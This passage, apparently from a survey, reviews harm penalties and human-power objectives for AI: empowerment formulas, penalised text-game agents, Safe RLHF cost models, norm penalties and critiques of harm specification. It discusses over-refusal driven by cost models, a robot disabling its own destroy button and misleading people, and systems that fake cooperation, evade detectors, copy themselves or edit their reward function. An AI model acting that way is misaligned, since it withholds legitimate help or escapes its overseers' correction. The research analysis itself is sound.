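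### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace the count of results with a count of goals that a person could actually achieve:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she had it, with a discount for delay. It allows for her mistakes and for what she expects others to do. ζ is set to 2, which favours reliable options. Two goals that she could each achieve with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

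For several people, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. A further formula combines the totals over time and penalises uncertainty and uneven power. Helping one person can disempower another, the problem that gives *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) its title, and the first formula limits such trades. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. If a robot takes away one person's last choice, no gain to the other can make up for it. If there are two others, raising both above 2 bits outweighs the loss. In a town of 1,000 people with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 10 to protect everyone's last choice from gains to the other 999.

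Heitzig and Potham make human power the robot's whole objective instead of subtracting lost power from a task reward. In their 2025 experiment, a person stood behind a locked door on a small board, and the robot didn't know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This was an easy case because there was only one person and opening the door helped with every goal behind it. The 2026 paper derives the formulas from axioms and reports no new experiments.

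It does predict how such a robot would behave. For example, if a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, the robot will ask for confirmation once. Asking once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again would lower it slightly.

The robot would also have a reason to cure an illness that limits what someone can do, whereas the agent-centred measures may penalise the cure. But it could still fail to count pain as a loss, because every possible goal has equal weight. If it hurts someone, she can no longer have a day without pain, but a day with pain is also a possible goal. The robot would also resist some harmless requests. If a recovering gambler asked it to block betting sites permanently, it would count the lost options against doing so, even though she wants to lose them. Heitzig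 and Potham suggest that the robot could learn people's actual goals and take them into account. This might solve both problems, but would bring back the difficulty of finding out what people value.

They also foresee that the robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve more. In most cases they modelled, the robot would let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive her of its help. Attainable utility preservation tries to discourage this kind of resistance by penalising gains in the agent's abilities, whereas this robot resists to protect the person's abilities.

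## Penalties for harm in trained systems

Researchers have tested most penalties for harm or lost options only in small simulations. Since 2021, they have also trained text-based systems by lowering their scores when a person or a program labels an act or a piece of text harmful. These penalties hardly ever have a baseline.

### Text adventures with an artificial conscience

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) turned 25 of the text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s into a test of moral behaviour. In these games, a player types commands such as "open door" and earns points for solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the morally significant events. They graded harm to others from 1 to 3, with 3 for killing a person, 2 for theft, and 1 for trespassing or killing a small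 plant.

The students marked an event if it would be significant under any one of five traditions, including law, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They called an act immoral if it had some bad aspect, even one that a good result might outweigh. They didn't compare the act with what would have happened otherwise.

The games often reward harm. Experts wrote a route through each game that reaches the maximum score, and 17.2% of the actions that earned points on these routes were immoral.

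The agent in the experiments chose among commands suggested by a small language model, GPT-2, and learned by trial and error how many points each was likely to bring. Hendrycks and colleagues tried two ways of making it avoid harm. The first, an ordinary penalty, subtracted 0.5 from the reward each time the agent acted immorally. The second, policy shaping, left the reward unchanged but subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of an immoral act's value when it was choosing what to do, which in effect banned the act. For both methods, they identified immoral acts using either the students' labels or a classifier trained to predict everyday moral judgments.

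The harm score in the table adds up the grades of all the immoral acts in one run of a game. Progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| | Harm score | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
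| Experts' routes | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the classifier cut the harm score by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which is roughly how much higher the unpenalised score is than the shaped one. Just over half of the fall came from two games, Starcross and Moonmist. In the other 23 games, the score fell by about 26%.

The agent lost hardly any progress, but it had made very little to begin with. The experts' routes include few unnecessary immoral acts, yet their average harm score is 14.12, so many puzzles probably require an act the students marked as immoral. An agent good enough to finish the games would have to give up points or break the ban.

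Hendrycks and colleagues report only one size of reward penalty, so their results don't show that policy shaping would beat a heavier one. If a theft leads to 5 points, an agent still gains from it after a deduction of 0.5, but not after a deduction of 10. Both methods also deducted the same amount for a murder as for a trespass.

The classifier was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions. It received each command as a short sentence, such as "I open door", without the setting or the result, so it couldn't distinguish pressing a button that would ring a bell from pressing one that would drown someone. The gap between the results with the classifier and those with the students' labels shows how much of the remaining harm came from poor detection.

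MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games released in 2023, extended this line of work. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) used classifiers for a fixed list of violations, such as stealing, trespassing and physical harm, to adjust agents' choices during play. An ordinary agent committed fewer violations as the classifiers were given more weight, and the fewest at a weight of 0.8. The classifiers only modestly improved an agent already trained with an artificial conscience, probably because that training had removed much of the bad behaviour.

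### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains with those predictions as its reward. A single preference combines judgments of helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a question about committing murder is also the most harmful.

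Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked paid annotators to judge the two separately. The annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model, C, on the second ranking together with the safety labels:

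P(answer y is more harmful than answer y′) = σ(C(y) − C(y′))

P(answer y is harmful) = σ(C(y))

Here σ converts a number into a probability. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance that the answer is harmful, a cost of 2 means an 88% chance, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Dai and colleagues couldn't guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, using the adjustable weight λ of the Lagrangian method. Harmless answers can therefore offset a harmful one in the average.

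Researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small language model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find questions that still produced harmful answers, and added those questions to the training set. The share of test answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual version of the Elo scale, these leads mean evaluators would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness.

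Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### The risk of over-refusal

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing to answer, and the cost model can encourage refusal even when answering would be harmless. In training, an answer's score is its helpfulness minus λ times its cost. Costs can be negative, so the score keeps rising as the cost falls further below zero.

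Suppose a frank answer about a medicine has a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of −1, while a refusal has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of −4. At λ = 1, the frank answer scores 5 and the refusal scores 6, so training favours the refusal, although the model classes both as harmless. The frank answer scores higher only if λ is below two-thirds. A penalty that stopped at zero, like the one in the counterfactual formula, would never favour the refusal here.

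The adjustable weight reduces this problem, because λ can fall once the average cost is within the limit. The rise in helpfulness also makes it unlikely that the final model refused everything. But the main results don't include a refusal rate, and many of the test questions were designed to draw out harmful answers, so the results don't show how often the model refused ordinary questions that merely sounded dangerous.

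*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model for a related reason. When annotators compare two harmless answers, the model has to learn that one is worse. It also penalises certain words heavily, whatever the context. The paper proposes a replacement that learns directly from labelled examples. On two safe answers, the original cost model gave scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and classed both as unsafe, while the replacement gave 0.05 and 0.35 and classed the first as safe. These two chosen examples illustrate the fault but don't show how common it is. The paper's method also uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable weight.

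Other successors kept more of the original design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that process images as well as text, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than the methods it was compared with. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reuses the published reward and cost models. It uses the same reward model for training and evaluation, so an answer that exploits an error in that model will also score well in the evaluation.

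*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper from the same line of work as Safe RLHF, has the same difficulty because it uses a cost model to measure the fall in cost after training. Safe RLHF's drop in harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% is stronger evidence because people labelled those answers.

### Penalising a broken norm

Designers can write down what counts as wrong instead of collecting labels. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) with Gemma2-2b, Google's small language model. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores more in any one round by defecting, but both score more if they cooperate than if they both defect. One version of the model lost 3 points whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated.

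Suppose that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. A penalty of 3 reduces the reward for defecting to 1, so the model does better by cooperating, though it earns 1 point less per round than it would by exploiting the other player without a penalty. This rule requires no baseline, only a record of the other player's last move. The penalty is the same however much the other player loses.

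The experimenters then tested the trained models on four other two-player games, and some of the learned behaviour carried over. A version trained to raise both players' total earnings had weaker results in coordination games. Swapping the labels for the two actions also caused problems, which wouldn't have happened if the models had learned only the norm.

*MoralReason* (2025) trained language models to reason according to a chosen moral theory, then tested them on written dilemmas unlike those in training. The score for agreement with deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657 in the model trained on that theory. The method also worked for utilitarianism but had trouble with virtue ethics. These scores measure which option a model picks in a written dilemma, and a model that picks the deontological option might still break the rule behind it when it has a task to finish.

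### What the labels measure

In all of these studies, the penalty depends on what the system said or did, not on whether anyone ended up worse off than they would otherwise have been. The two can easily differ. If a user asks how to open a lock, an annotator may label the answer harmful, even though the same instructions appear at the top of any web search and a burglary that follows would have happened anyway. If another user describes chest pain and the model replies kindly that it is probably indigestion, the reply looks safe, but the user may die because they did not go to hospital as they otherwise would have.

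A reward based on such labels is factual in Richens and colleagues' sense, so their theorem about needless harm applies to it. Annotators could try to imagine what the user would have done without the answer, but they would have to guess, because they have never met the user.

The labels also depend on who applies them. Two annotators of the text adventures independently labelled 42 scenes. They agreed on the broad category every time and on the grade 95% of the time. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time and on helpfulness 69.00% of the time. When annotators gave a single overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65%. If each comparison has two possible answers, random choices would agree 50% of the time.

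Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap in agreement. The students worked from a shared list of graded examples, and the games spelled out the consequences of each act, while the paid annotators had to rank answers that might be almost equally safe. The students' high agreement therefore shows that they applied their scheme consistently, but many other people might still reject the scheme. For example, someone who cares little for plants would disagree that killing one is a third as bad as murder.

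### Whether a complete specification is impossible

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no amount of data or careful labelling can produce a complete specification of harm. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. H(O) is the uncertainty about the true classification, measured in bits. I(O; I), called mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's central theorem applies to any specification of a standard that lies outside it:

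I(O; I) < H(O)

For example, if half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that correctly classifies 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones provides about 0.53 bits, which leaves a gap of about 0.47 bits. According to the theorem, some gap always remains.

Young argues that the true standard is external to the specification, and so contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine the standard completely, which contradicts this, so Young concludes that no specification is perfect.

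The first statement assumes the conclusion. A specification can fully capture a standard that comes from outside it. Suppose a law forbids driving above 120 km/h, and an engineer builds a device that flags every speed above 120. The legislature set the standard, yet the device classifies every speed correctly, so I(O; I) equals H(O). Information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is no greater than H(O), and Young uses this weaker form in a later passage about testing the claim. Harm may well be harder to capture than speed, but the proof contains no argument to show that it is.

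Young also proposes I(O; I) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning better alignment. Mutual information measures how well one set of labels predicts another, so a specification that labelled every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful would still get a perfect score of 1.

In Young's main example, a medical system has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. People who want to minimise total harm may disagree with people who want to minimise the worst harm to any individual, and no single rule can satisfy both groups.

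The annotators' disagreement gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. If two people disagree on about 33% of comparisons, a model that gives one answer to each comparison can match both of them on the 67% where they agree but only one of them on the rest, so it can match them at most 83% of the time on average. More data wouldn't raise that limit. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, so some of its errors may come from disagreement and others from flaws that better training could remove. Young advises building systems that recognise when they are uncertain about harm, which is sensible even without the theorem.

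### Why a penalty may not produce an aversion to harm

Even with perfect labels, training would penalise only the harm that someone detects. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught.

Suppose a shortcut that injures someone earns 10 points, and designers deduct 30 when they notice the injury, which happens 20% of the time. The average deduction is 6, so the shortcut still earns a net 4 points on average. Raising the deduction to 100 makes the average deduction 20, and the shortcut then loses a net 10 points. But if the system can recognise situations in which the chance of detection is only 5%, the average deduction there is 5, so the shortcut earns a net 5 points and training rewards the system for causing harm in those situations.

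Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, and thinks nearly all published reward functions are of this kind. He predicts that such reward functions will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. His prediction covers future systems that learn much as the human brain does, and language models whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning. He argues for it without experimental evidence, but it fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that a model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

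Byrnes contrasts such systems with people. He says he would refuse to vaporise a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody could find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant. A reward function could imitate this by responding to a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Designers would need a reliable way to read those states, and a system trained against a detector for harmful thoughts might learn to represent those thoughts in a form the detector misses.

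Even if the reward function can detect harm, its penalty may come too late to prevent it. Many planning systems judge a plan by a learned estimate of future reward, and this estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any in training. The reward function corrects the estimate only after the system has carried out the plan, and by then the system may have copied itself onto the internet or edited its own reward function.

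The gap between the estimate and the reward can also be useful. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would reward them for taking it. A learned aversion to harm could likewise persist even if the reward function sometimes rewarded harm. But designers can't get this benefit simply by stopping training early, because a system trained too little may keep whatever crude motives it happened to pick up. A system trained too much may learn to exploit every error in the reward function, and Byrnes has no solution to this trade-off.

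Tests of trained systems cover only a narrow range of situations. Safe RLHF, for instance, trained its model on single questions and answers, so its results don't show how the model would behave in a long conversation. Tennant and colleagues say one drawback of learned morality is that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around a model and leave what lies underneath unchanged.

Suppose training nevertheless instils a real aversion to killing, which becomes active whenever the system considers a plan that would kill someone. This aversion might be weaker than it looks. A goal such as making paperclips gives a system reasons to learn new skills and make long plans, and each success strengthens the goal. An aversion to killing only rules out plans, so it has fewer opportunities to develop. In pursuing its other goals, the system may then favour plans in which the killing is hard to notice,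 such as a long chain of purchases that ends with a town losing its water supply. It might even favour a change to itself that weakens the aversion, as long as planning the change doesn't make it think of killing.

This is a hypothesis about how learned motives interact, and none of the experiments above tests it. If it is right, designers would do better to train a system to protect people, because that goal would also generate plans and grow stronger with use. But a system with a strong goal of protecting people would have the same reasons to interfere in their lives as one penalised for every harm it fails to prevent.
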